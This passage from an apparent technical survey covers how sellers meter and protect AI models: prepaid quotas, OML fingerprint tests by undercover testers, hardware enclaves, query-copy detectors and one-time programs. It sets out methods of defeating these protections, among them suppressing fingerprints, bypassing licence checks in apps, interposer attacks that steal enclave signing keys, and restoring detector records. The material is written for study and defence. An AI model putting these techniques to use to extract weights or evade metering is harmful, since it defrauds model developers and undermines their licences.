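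A seller should worry more about whether a customer can repeat an attack than about how many customers try it. If customers can reset the balance at home, as with MLCapsule, only the speed of the computer limits how many extra queries they get. The seller's server can cap that number if customers have to request the extra queries from it.

### Small quotas and expiry dates

Smaller quotas do little to reduce losses if they renew more often and a cheat can beat the counter each time. A cheat who gains an extra 1,000 queries every month gets $18 worth in a year. If the seller switches to 250 queries a week, a cheat who gains an extra quota every week gets $19.50 worth in a year.

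Small quotas do help if the seller has some chance of catching the cheat at each contact, for example because the same customer keeps reporting dead laptops. If that chance is *c*, the cheat gains an average of 1/*c* extra quotas before the seller closes the account, so the loss per broken device is

*q* × *p* / *c*

If a cheating customer has a one-in-four chance of being caught each time they take an extra quota, they get four extra quotas on average. That costs the seller $6 if each quota is 1,000 queries, but $1.50 if each is 250. The saving will be smaller if frequent small frauds are harder to spot than occasional large ones.

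Shrinking the quota does almost nothing to prevent unlimited use, because a customer who can reset the balance can reset a small one too. An expiry date works better. If the model stops working after one day without contact, a broken PC in the example can run about $300 worth of unpaid queries before it has to reconnect, compared with $9,000 after 30 days. But each contact starts another day, so the total over a month is the same unless the seller notices something wrong and refuses to renew.

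An expiry date works only if the device has a protected clock and the customer has not removed the meter or copied the decrypted weights.

These limits inconvenience honest customers. Someone who spends three weeks on a ship and asks 50 questions a day needs a quota of at least 1,050 and an expiry date at least 21 days away. If the seller offers the same terms to everybody, it can lose about $6,300 worth of queries in that time on a PC running the image model whose counter has been beaten. It would make more sense to start new customers on short periods and offer longer ones to those with a good record, or to a shipping company that has signed a contract.

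Expiry dates help honest customers by making refunds safer. As with a lost dongle, a customer may find a lost laptop after the seller has replaced its queries, and then have both sets. If the old queries expire at the end of the month, the seller can wait until then to replace them.

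## OML: open distribution with usage reports, fingerprints and penalties

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a payment scheme for companies that offer a model to the public. The developer gives the company the weights, and the company reports and pays for every query it answers. Undercover testers working for the developer pose as ordinary users and look for queries the company failed to report. This check can't catch a customer who queries the model alone on a laptop, because nobody else has a record of those queries. Several members of the team work at the Sentient Foundation, which is building a platform for AI models owned by the communities that make them.

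OML stands for open, monetizable and loyal. A model is open if people can download it and run it on their own hardware. It is monetizable if each use needs the owner's permission and customers do better by paying than by cheating. It is loyal if it enforces the owner's rules, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, before it produces an answer. Loyalty is the harder goal because the owner can collect an unpaid fee afterwards but cannot take back a harmful answer.

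An ideal OML model would give good answers only to queries that came with a valid permission, and nobody could remove its permission check. Cheng and colleagues estimate that doing this with encryption alone would often make a model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Their practical version, OML 1.0, lets the model run without permission and tries to catch the offender afterwards. They call this "next-day security" and acknowledge that it does not deliver loyalty. In *Training AI to be Loyal*, Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) describe OML 1.0 as only "semi-open", presumably because a company has to sign an agreement before it gets the weights. They plan a fully open OML 2.0.

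### Permissions and secret questions

Suppose a travel website wants to run the model as a chatbot. The website, which OML calls the host, signs a licence, deposits collateral with the platform and receives its own copy of the model. When a user asks about trains to Lisbon, the host sends the question to the platform. The platform records the question for billing and returns a signed permission, which the host keeps as a receipt. The host then runs the model on its own computers and shows the user the answer.

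A dishonest host would run the model without requesting permission, to save the fee. To catch such hosts, the platform trains fingerprints into each copy before releasing it. A fingerprint is a secret question with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. A tester visits the website like any other user, asks one of these questions and sends the answer to the platform. If the host requested permission for that question, it has paid and nothing happens. Otherwise, the platform compares the answer with the secret one. If they match, the platform takes this as proof that the host ran the model without paying, and the host loses its collateral. If they differ, the platform assumes that the host used some other model, which it is free to do.

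The host does not know which users are testers, so it risks being caught with every query it hides. Suppose it reports 98.6% of its queries and hides the rest at random. The chance that it reports all 1,024 test queries is 0.986¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in a million. With 8,192 tests, even a host that reports 99.8% would almost certainly be caught.

Each fingerprint works only once, because using it as evidence reveals the question to the host, who can then block it. At ten tests a day, 1,024 fingerprints would last about three and a half months.

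Testers can also cheat, by warning the host or falsely reporting a breach. Cheng and colleagues would give each tester different questions and keep the answers secret from all testers. A bribed tester can then give away only their own questions, and one who never contacted the host cannot supply the right answer. The scheme still needs at least one honest tester with enough questions. To stop the platform from making false accusations, the researchers also suggest fixing the secret answers in advance with a cryptographic hash, so it cannot pick a convenient "fingerprint" later.

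### How many fingerprints a model can carry

Training a model to give odd answers can damage its other abilities. Cheng and colleagues used fingerprints that paired ordinary English text with random words. They found that Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, could learn about 1,000 of them and keep nearly its original accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a host might do to improve it. The model kept 712 fingerprints when it started with 1,024, but only 1,171 when it started with 8,192.

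Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* by choosing more plausible answers. One of their examples of the older method pairs a sentence about proteins with a remark about Le Corbusier's architecture, and the model has to change a lot to learn such a connection. Their own method, Perinucleus sampling, chooses an answer that has some probability but that the model would rarely give. It ranks the possible next tokens, excludes the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. In one example, a sentence saying that proteins "play a vital role" continues with "as enzymes in the body".

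With this method, Llama-3.1-8B carried 24,576 fingerprints without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. In a test with 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. The results for 1,024 fingerprints show how much depends on the choice of answers:

| Secret answers | Extra steps to preserve the model's abilities | Benchmark score | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
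| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The extra steps mix ordinary text into the training and repeatedly pull the weights back towards their original values. This keeps the model closer to the original but also makes the fingerprints easier to erase.

Hosts also add their own instructions to users' questions, which can stop a fingerprint from working even when the host isn't trying to cheat. Cheng and colleagues tried ten such instructions, including one to answer like Shakespeare. Only 61.9% of fingerprints still worked in the basic version of Mistral 7B, and 47.1% in the version trained to follow instructions. Training the fingerprints together with a range of other instructions raised both figures to about 98%. The instruction-following version stayed as accurate as before, but the basic version's score fell from 0.55 to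 0.46.

### Hosts who pool their copies

If every host's copy has different fingerprints, three hosts can work together to find them. They put each user's question to all three copies. The copies mostly agree on an ordinary question, but on a secret question one copy gives a strange answer, and the hosts can return an answer from one of the other two.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. In their simulation, the developer has 2,048 fingerprints and shares 2,048 copies of the model. Each copy has a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint, so it carries about 500. Any three copies share about 29 fingerprints (0.243³ × 2,048) and give the same secret answers to those questions. For each fingerprint the developer detects, it adds a point to every copy that carries it. The copy with the most points almost always belongs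 to one of the colluding hosts.

Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of fingerprints that guarantees detection of a group of K hosts grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, so going from three hosts to five multiplies it by about 770. But a group of five has to run five copies of the model for every query, which may well cost more than the fees it avoids.

The defence assumes that the hosts give the secret answer when all their copies agree on it. The hosts could avoid giving it by including a model that never had the fingerprints. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that combine several language models. In one, the models check each other's candidate answers, which suppresses the fingerprints while the combined system performs as well as before.

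Colluding customers can also merge their copies by averaging the weights. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for image generators, the merged model's fingerprint may not reliably match any of the customers' copies. The paper proposes preparing the copies so that a merged model does not work properly. This would also be useful for offline sales, because the developer does not have to detect anything.

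### Hosts who suppress the answers

A single host can evade fingerprint tests without any partners. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues, including several of OML's designers, attacked ten fingerprinting methods as a dishonest host would. Their attack on Perinucleus fingerprints evaded every test while reducing the model's benchmark performance by less than 5%.

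That test used only 16 fingerprints, but adding more would probably not help, since they all have the same weakness. A model gives a memorised answer with unusual confidence, and the tester looks for particular words, so the host can recognise such answers and steer the model away from them. Training the fingerprints less firmly would make them harder to spot, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.

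The most robust method was a watermark, a slight statistical preference in the model's choice of words. The host evaded 65% of the tests but lost 8% of the model's performance in doing so. In a watermark for French text, for example, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into a "green" quarter and a "red" remainder, and training makes the model favour green tokens when it writes French. In 10,000 tokens from an ordinary model, about 2,500 would be green, with a standard deviation of 43. The chance of an ordinary model producing more than 2,673 is about 3 in 100,000.

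The watermark can make the model write worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier version whose designers had reported little harm. When the model wrote stories in French, that watermark lowered their average rating from GPT-5 from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. The paper's improved version favours a green token only when the model scores it nearly as high as its first choice. With this version, perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict, rose by only about 2%.

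This weaker signal survives fine-tuning, added instructions and model compression, but a tester may need up to 1,000 answers to detect it. The tests do not cover a host who tries to work out which tokens are green, as in the 2025 attack.

A watermark has one advantage for OML: the platform can test for it with any question in French, so it does not use up its secret questions. But detecting the watermark in 1,000 answers shows only that the host runs the model, which an honest host does too. To prove unpaid use, the platform would have to test only the answers that were given without a permission. If the host hides 10% of its queries, the testers would need to ask about 10,000 questions to collect 1,000 such answers.

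A developer may not need to alter a model to fingerprint it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) looks for questions with a limited choice of answers that the model already answers differently from unrelated models. This avoids any loss of quality. The method cannot distinguish one host's copy from another's, but a tester who visits a host's website already knows whose copy it is.

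### How much collateral would deter a host

Let *d* be the chance that a host is caught in a given period, *C* its collateral and *F* the fees it avoids by cheating. Cheating stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the saving:

*d* × *C* > *F*

Suppose the travel website answers a million queries a month, for which it owes $1,500 at Google's old price, and testers ask it ten secret questions a month. If it hides 10% of its queries, it saves $150. The chance that at least one test falls among the hidden queries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so collateral of just over $230 is enough to make the expected penalty exceed the saving. The last column of the table is for a host that has learned to suppress 19 out of 20 fingerprints.

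| Share of queries hidden | Fees avoided per month | Collateral needed if every fingerprint works | Collateral needed if 1 in 20 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 | $157 | $3,007 |
| 10% | $150 | $230 | $3,068 |
| 100% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,738 |

If the fingerprints work, collateral worth one month's fees is enough to deter any amount of cheating. Even if most of them fail, two and a half months' fees would be enough. But if the host can suppress all of them, as in the 2025 tests, *d* is zero and no amount of collateral deters cheating.

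The platform also has to avoid punishing honest hosts. Perinucleus answers are designed to be fairly plausible, so an unrelated model may give one by chance. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that the probability of this was below 10% for most models on most questions. Suppose the probability is 10%, a cautious figure, and the website honestly uses another model for a tenth of its queries, which it may do without permission. If one match is enough for a penalty, the website has a 9.6% chance of losing its collateral each month.

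Requiring three matches cuts that risk to about 1 in 9,000 but also makes cheating harder to detect. For a host that hides 10% of its queries, the chance of detection falls from 65% to 7%, and the collateral needed rises from $230 to about $2,100. Longer secret answers might work better, since an unrelated model is less likely to produce a whole phrase by accident.

These calculations also don't account for the fact that a host that loses its collateral still has the weights, and could reopen under another name without a licence. To deter that, the developer would need to require collateral closer to the value of the model, which a small travel website could hardly afford.

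### Use that no tester can see

OML 1.0 does not work offline. Each permission covers one particular query, so a host cannot collect permissions before it disconnects. The platform may also see what users ask, because in the detailed protocol the host sends it the query itself. Cheng and colleagues list privacy as something that fingerprinting loses when used for payment. Sending the query would rule out the customers MLCapsule was meant for, whose data must not leave their own machines. The general definition of OML uses a hash of the query instead, which should be enough for checking whether the host reported a test question.

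A developer could let a laptop store its usage reports and send them once a month, but testers still could not send questions to a private laptop, so *d* would be zero. Cheng and colleagues' design is for hosts who sell access to the public. Those hosts are online anyway and open to anyone, so this is not really a fault in the design.

Some customers fall in between, such as a hospital that runs the model on an internal network for 2,000 staff. Its licence could let the developer give an auditor an ordinary staff account. The auditor would ask the model a few secret questions during the year and later check whether they appear in the hospital's usage report. This would work without an internet connection, as long as the hospital did not know which account was the auditor's.

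Fingerprints in a model on a customer's laptop become useful only if the customer later offers the model to the public. The developer can then query the new service and, if each customer's copy has its own fingerprints, identify whose copy it is.

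## Extracting or copying the model instead of cheating the meter

A customer who extracts a model's weights can run the model without the meter. Researchers have extracted models from most of the protected phone apps they managed to test, and in 2025 they broke the trusted execution environments in recent server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A customer can also pay for every query and train a substitute on the answers, 100,000 of which cost $150 at Google's old price.

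### Models in phone apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large study of how app developers protect their models, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. They checked for encryption by measuring how random each model file looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app could get the model.

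Of the Google Play apps, 26% encrypted their models, compared with 66% of those in the larger Chinese store. One reason may be that many of the Chinese apps used face-recognition models from specialist companies such as SenseTime, which had a commercial reason to protect them.

Encryption often failed too. The researchers tried 82 apps that seemed to encrypt their models, but could run the AI feature in only 29 of them, in part because some loan apps required a local bank account. They extracted the model from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). Most of these apps left a decrypted copy in memory, where the phone's owner could get at it. One loan app encrypted its models twice, and the researchers still recovered them.

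The 62% is a rough figure, because the researchers favoured popular models when they chose Chinese apps to test. The 11 models they failed to extract may not be safe, since the researchers deliberately kept their tool simple. The problem also affected far more than 18 apps, because 347 apps used the same models with the same protection.

The companies that sold these models charged flat licence fees instead of counting queries. According to Sun and colleagues, the face-recognition company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence that covered any number of devices. A cheaper kind of licence cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices, each of which had to go online for approval. A flat fee gives the customer no balance to roll back, but someone can still steal the licence. App companies usually shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app. The researchers found 60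 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared, and suspected that much of this use was illegal.

They also told 12 large companies that their models had leaked. Five replied. One said it was waiting for hardware that could protect its models, and another had found no practical way to stop people reusing them.

### Running the model without its licence check

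Later work has made extraction more automatic. In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) re-ran published attacks and found that reading models from memory still worked but was hard to do at scale. The attacker has to trigger each app's AI feature, which can require registering an account. The stolen file may also be useless until the attacker works out what kind of input the model expects.

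A tool called DeMistify avoids much of this difficulty. It finds the parts of an app that prepare the input and run the model, then writes a script that lets the attacker run the model through the app's own code. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) and could bypass licence checks. For a vendor selling queries, this is nearly as bad as losing the weights, because the attacker doesn't have to understand the model file to keep using the app and skip the code that charges them.

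Developers now have more ways to make extraction harder, but the software defences that Huang and colleagues review in their 2026 survey are only partly effective. DynaMO disguises a model's weights so that they make sense only when combined as the model runs. This reduced the share of weights that an attack recovered from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased memory use by 28.1%. MMGuard makes a model work only inside the app it came with. It succeeded with 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup. But the app itself enforces this restriction, and the phone's owner can alter the app.

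Huang and colleagues still consider model theft "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and their own software for running models. Theft is probably getting easier now that AI agents can rebuild a program's source code. A seller should assume that some customer will extract any model protected only by software.

### Cheap attacks on protected server memory

A TEE should stop these attacks by keeping the decrypted model out of the operating system's reach. But a large model does not fit inside the processor, so most of it has to be stored in separate memory chips. The processor encrypts the data it sends to those chips, but the machine's owner can reach the wires that carry it.

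In 2025, researchers published three attacks on those wires: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. Besides SGX, the attacks affect Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two newer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Type of memory | TEEs affected | What the attacker gains |
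|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The power to change protected data or put back an older version |
| WireTap | $1,000 at most | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Secrets held in protected memory, and false attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Keys for signing attestations, and other secret keys |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 covering both Battering RAM and WireTap. These prices are far lower than expected. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, built their equipment mostly from second-hand parts. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points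 out that the attacker also needs control of the operating system, but a customer already has that on their own machine.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data. The processors they target always encrypt a given value the same way when it is stored at the same place in memory. An observer can therefore recognise a value that appears twice and gradually work out secrets without the encryption key. Battering RAM also interferes with the memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts and passes the usual checks, then redirects the processor to places in memory the attacker controls.

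The older desktop version of SGX, which MLCapsule used, had stronger memory encryption that also blocked replayed data. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version weakened this encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The enclaves with enough memory for a large language model are therefore the ones that a cheap interposer can break.

TEE.fail worked on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server chips. The researchers took a signing key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false attestations for any program. They also used an attestation from a different computer to make a job on an Nvidia graphics chip appear protected when it was running outside any TEE. They read an application's own secret key straight from its enclave too, so repairing the attestation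 system alone would not protect such keys.

A model's weights can leak in a similar way. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted data.

The chip makers do not regard these vulnerabilities as faults they need to fix. Intel (2025) responded that WireTap and Battering RAM both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is not designed to prevent physical attacks. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

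### When the attacker owns the machine

The makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, the main use of these processors. A bank that rents a server from a cloud company can expect guards and locked doors to keep strangers away from the memory modules. But when a developer sells a model to run on the customer's own server, the customer controls physical access to those modules.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 queries for a model that runs on its own Xeon server. The company uses a stolen key to sign a false attestation that the genuine metering program is running on an up-to-date machine. The developer checks the attestation, accepts it, and sends the model's decryption key and the balance of 1,000 queries. Both go to a program the company wrote itself, which saves the decrypted weights to disk and ignores the balance.

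Battering RAM raises a separate problem for meters that keep their count only in working memory and need a new key for every 1,000 queries. An attacker who can put back an older version of protected memory could, in principle, return the count to an earlier value without restarting the enclave, so the key would remain in memory.

Few customers would build an interposer just to save on queries. At Google's old price, $50 buys about 33,000 queries and $1,000 buys about 667,000. The weights are worth more. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a face-recognition model cost about $772,000, mostly for five engineers' salaries over a year. A competitor who could take such a model for $1,000 would save more than 99% of the development cost.

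The main defence so far is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept attestations only from processors in known, secure data centres. This would suit a developer whose customers rent space in a data centre that neither side controls. It does not help with a customer's laptop or on-site server, where customers most want a model that works offline.

Phones may be harder to attack this way. These experiments used servers with removable memory modules, but a phone's memory is normally fixed in place, so the same interposers would not fit. A phone's TEE might still be vulnerable to an owner with other tools.

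### The price of copying a model from its answers

Query-based copying requires no tampering. The customer might train a substitute starting from a free public model, which already has most of the general ability they need. The copy's quality depends on the task and the questions asked, but Nayan and colleagues conclude from their survey that such copies can be highly accurate.

A quota limits how many answers each buyer can collect. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a substitute model takes queries "on the scale of 1000s". A few prepaid packages are enough to supply that many.

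| Answers collected | Price at $1.50 per 1,000 | Time for MobileNet at MLCapsule's speed | Time for a language model at half a minute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.50 | 7 minutes | 8 hours |
| 5,000 | $7.50 | 36 minutes | 1.7 days |
| 100,000 | $150 | 12 hours | 35 days |
| 1,000,000 | $1,500 | 5 days | 347 days |

A limit of 1,000 queries a month per customer doesn't stop 100 people from buying one package each and combining their answers. Together they would collect 100,000 query-answer pairs for $150, even with every meter working correctly. With a language model, they also save time, because 100 laptops produce in about eight hours what one would produce in 35 days.

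A customer who can cheat the counter doesn't need the other 99 people. They can buy one package for $1.50 and restore the old balance whenever it runs out, which saves $148.50. That is a small saving for somebody who intends to build a rival product, so cheating the counter helps them mainly by removing a cap on queries per customer.

Raising the price would not stop copying either. People who train a model normally pay someone to label the examples, at $0.012 to $0.84 per item according to Sun and colleagues. That is 8 to 560 times the $0.0015 Google used to charge for each of the model's answers. To make 100,000 answers cost as much as developing the face-recognition model, the seller would have to charge $7.72 per query, over 5,000 times Google's old price, and no honest customer would pay that to label a photograph.

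Someone who copies the model saves less than someone who steals its weights, because the copier still has to pay for engineers and computers. The copy may also be worse than the original, whereas stolen weights give exactly the same answers. A seller may therefore need to worry more about extraction when facing a skilled competitor, and more about copying when facing customers who can train a model but cannot break into an enclave.

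These query counts may not apply to language models. Nayan and colleagues note that most copying experiments have used standard collections of images, where each answer is a single label. A language model's answer can run to hundreds of words, so it provides more training material than a label, but there is also far more to copy. Copying only the ability to sort customer complaints presumably takes many fewer answers than copying everything the original can do. Sellers would also charge more per answer, but at ten times Google's old price, 100,000 answers would cost only $1,500.

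### Detectors that look for suspicious queries

If neither the price nor the quota prevents copying, the developer can try to detect it. On an offline device, a detector has to run alongside the model and can check only the queries made on that device.

MLCapsule includes two detectors. One examines each input separately and keeps no record. Hanzlik and colleagues trained it to spot images that attackers construct to learn how a network is built, such as how many layers it has. In a test with handwritten digits, it correctly classified all 500 attack images and all 500 ordinary ones, and added less than a millisecond per query. However, the attack was not designed to avoid detection, and the researchers expect a stealthier version to be much harder to detect.

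The second detector, PRADA, is meant to catch copying and does keep a record of queries. It stores only queries that differ enough from those already stored. An honest customer's photographs vary, so their record grows steadily. A copier who generates artificial images tends to send many similar ones, so the record grows more slowly and PRADA raises an alarm.

PRADA slows queries down because it compares each one with all the stored ones. With 3,000 stored queries, which correspond to roughly 5,000 honest ones, it delayed each photograph of a traffic sign by almost two seconds, making the query about five times slower. For very small images the delay was about 35 milliseconds. Nayan and colleagues report that PRADA often detects abnormal queries with 100% accuracy, but they also describe a copying attack that uses ordinary public data so that its queries look natural. A large collection of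 holiday photographs looks much the same to a detector whether the customer wants the labels for an album or for training a rival model.

(MLCapsule has a third defence, against attackers who want to find out whether a particular photograph was in the training data. It makes the model's stated confidence less precise and does not change which label comes first, so it would hardly hinder someone who copies the labels.)

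### SODA and its false alarms

SODA aims to catch a customer much sooner, within 50 queries. It addresses a smaller theft than copying a whole model. In its example, a bank's app uses a model to choose credit-card offers. By entering made-up personal details, a customer could discover which offers exist and which details would get the best one. In tests with two simple types of model, 100 random queries revealed over 90% of the possible answers. Fifty queries cost 7.5 cents at Google's old price, so no realistic quota would prevent this kind of theft.

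SODA combines three measurements: how much each query differs from the model's training data, how far apart the customer's queries are, and how varied the answers have been. Queries that are too similar can be as suspicious as queries that are too different, because an attacker may be changing one input slightly to see when the answer changes. If the combined score moves more than 20% away from what is normal at that stage, SODA treats the customer as an attacker and can suspend them.

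Atrey and colleagues tested SODA on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with models that recognise handwritten digits and models that use a phone's sensors to recognise activities such as walking. The main result is 89% accuracy in under 50 queries. For a neural network that recognised activities, adding SODA raised the time per query from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds and lowered the model's accuracy from 94.7% to 92.9%.

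The 89% figure hides a serious problem for a seller. It comes from one of the tests on activity recognition, and the published percentages fit a group of 100 attackers and 30 honest users. SODA caught 95 of the attackers but also accused 9 of the 30 honest users. That might not matter much in a test where most users are attackers, but among real customers most are honest. If 2% of 10,000 customers were attackers, the same rates would give these results:

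| | Number of customers | Number accused |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 190 |
| Honest customers | 9,800 | 2,940 |

About 94% of the users SODA accused would be innocent, and all of them would have paid in advance. SODA did much better in the tests with handwritten digits, where it accused no honest users and caught 78 to 86% of the attackers, depending on the model. The activity test included only 30 honest people, so the true rate of false alarms is uncertain, and a seller would want to measure it on its own customers before letting SODA lock anyone out.

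SODA did better overall than PRADA in these tests, but the comparison is a little unfair because PRADA needs at least 100 queries before it starts to work, and the tests stopped at 50. In the digit tests, PRADA's scores are the same as those of a detector that flags everyone.

### Erasing the detector's memory

A detector that relies on past queries has the same weakness as a prepaid balance, because the customer may be able to restore an older copy of the stored record. SODA keeps its record of earlier queries and answers in encrypted files on the customer's device. If the customer deletes these files, SODA stops running and blocks the customer for a time. It also regularly uploads copies to a server so that it can recover the record. But Atrey and colleagues do not discuss a customer who restores an older copy of the files, which would be valid, correctly encrypted and in the expected place.

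Suppose a customer copies SODA's files before the first query, runs 40 queries, restores the files and runs 40 more. After 25 rounds they have used a full package of 1,000 queries, and SODA has never compared more than 40 at a time. Shorter rounds would make SODA less reliable, since it would have fewer queries to compare. The server could detect this if a customer's uploaded history becomes shorter, but an offline device may not upload anything for weeks.

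PRADA fails in the same way inside MLCapsule. MLCapsule's first detector still works because it checks each image separately and has no memory to erase. But it is designed to detect attempts to discover the network's structure, so it misses a customer who copies the model using ordinary photographs.

The developer can protect the detector's record with the same hardware counter that protects the balance. The enclave would add a hash of the record to the sealed file that holds the balance, so an old record would no longer match. This needs no second counter and no extra writes to flash memory. But a customer who bypasses the counter defeats both the query limit and the detector.

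Even a record that nobody can erase covers only one device. If 100 people each buy 1,000 queries to copy a model together, each device's detector receives only 1% of the queries. The copiers can also make each person's queries look natural, for instance by giving one person all the pictures of dogs and another all the pictures of cars. Atrey and colleagues leave generative models and colluding attackers to future research.

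SODA also assumes that the customer cannot read a running program's memory. The app studies suggest that this is optimistic for ordinary software, so the detector should run inside an enclave, as in MLCapsule. Otherwise a customer can remove it just as they could remove the licence check.

The developer's best opportunity to catch someone copying the model is probably when the customer goes online to buy more queries. SODA's record contains only condensed versions of the queries, so the device could send it without handing over the customer's photographs. The developer could then compare customers' records and refuse to sell another package to a group whose queries seem to be parts of the same copying attempt. This check would miss a copier who already has enough answers and doesn't need to buy more.

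## Programs that can be run only once or k times

Every meter described so far depends on hardware or a server that the customer is not supposed to control. Cryptographers have studied whether a program could limit its own use without either.

An ordinary program cannot limit how many times it is run. Suppose a developer sells a model that should answer one question and then stop working. After answering, the program might erase its own code, scramble its weights or hide a mark on the disk. But the customer can install it in a virtual machine and save a copy of that machine before asking anything. Restoring the copy after the first answer returns the program to its original state, so it will answer again. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, note that no assumption about hard mathematical problems can replace secure hardware or a network connection.

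Limiting a program to one use protects nothing if a single answer lets the customer work out all the others. For example, suppose a program adds a secret number to whatever number the customer enters. A customer who enters 0 sees the secret and can calculate every other answer by hand. This exception doesn't apply to an AI model, because its label for one photograph reveals very little about its label for the next.

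In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum worked out how little hardware is enough to limit how many times a program can run. A customer can run a one-time program on one input of their choice, and learns nothing about the program beyond what the answer reveals. A k-time program allows k inputs.

### A memory that gives up only one key

The proposed hardware is a one-time memory, a small device that stores two secret keys. When the customer enters 0 or 1, the device outputs the matching key and never outputs the other.

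The device has one extra bit, which starts at 0. When the customer makes a choice, the device checks that this bit is still 0, changes it to 1 and reads out the chosen key. It never accesses the other key, so a customer who measures the device's power use learns nothing about that key. The design assumes that nobody can reset the extra bit or read memory the device has not accessed. The device needs no processor, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected it to be about as cheap and disposable as the radio tags in clothing.

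The rest of the program is software, in the form of a garbled circuit. The developer converts the program into logic gates, which each combine two bits into one, and then encrypts the table of results for each gate. Take a tiny program with two yes-or-no inputs that answers 1 only if both inputs are 1. The developer makes keys A0 and A1 for the first input and B0 and B1 for the second, and encrypts each possible answer with two of them:

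| Customer's input | Keys that open the row | Answer inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A0 and B0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | A0 and B1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | A1 and B0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | A1 and B1 | 1 |

The developer shuffles the rows, puts the first pair of keys in one memory and the second pair in another, and sends everything to the customer. A customer whose input is 1, 0 gets A1 and B0, which open one row and give the answer 0. Every other row needs A0 or B1, which the memories will never release. In a larger circuit, most rows contain a key for the next gate instead of an answer. The customer unlocks one row per gate and cannot tell which bits the keys stand for until the end.

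The usual security proof for garbled circuits doesn't cover this simple version, because it assumes that the customer chooses the whole input before seeing the circuit. Here they can read the first memory and study the circuit before deciding which key to read from the second. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a random bit to each memory, which the customer gets whichever key they choose. The developer uses these bits to disguise the final answer. If the bits are 1 and 0, for example, together they flip the answer, so the developer stores 1 in the customer's row instead of 0, and the customer has to flip it back. They can't do this until they have read both memories, and by then their input is fixed.

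### Why k uses need k circuits

A developer who sells two uses can't safely save space by supplying one circuit with two sets of memories that hold the same keys. The customer could enter 0, 0 the first time to get A0 and B0, then 1, 1 to get A1 and B1. These four keys open all four rows, so the customer would get four answers after paying for two.

Reusing a circuit exposes more answers as the input gets longer, and the number grows quickly. With 20 input bits, a customer who has the keys for two inputs that differ in every bit has all 40 keys, and can use them to compute more than a million answers. Each use therefore needs a new circuit with new keys, so a package of 1,000 queries needs 1,000 circuits.

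Even one run of an AI model would need many one-time memories and a very large circuit. Each bit of input needs its own one-time memory, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, would need about 1.2 million. A language model with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion multiplications per token. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 100 gates, and each garbled gate takes up 32 bytes, so the circuit for one token would take up about 26 terabytes. The circuit also has to allow for the program's longest possible run, so if the model may write up to 1,000 tokens, the developer has to send a circuit for all 1,000, even if the answer takes only three.

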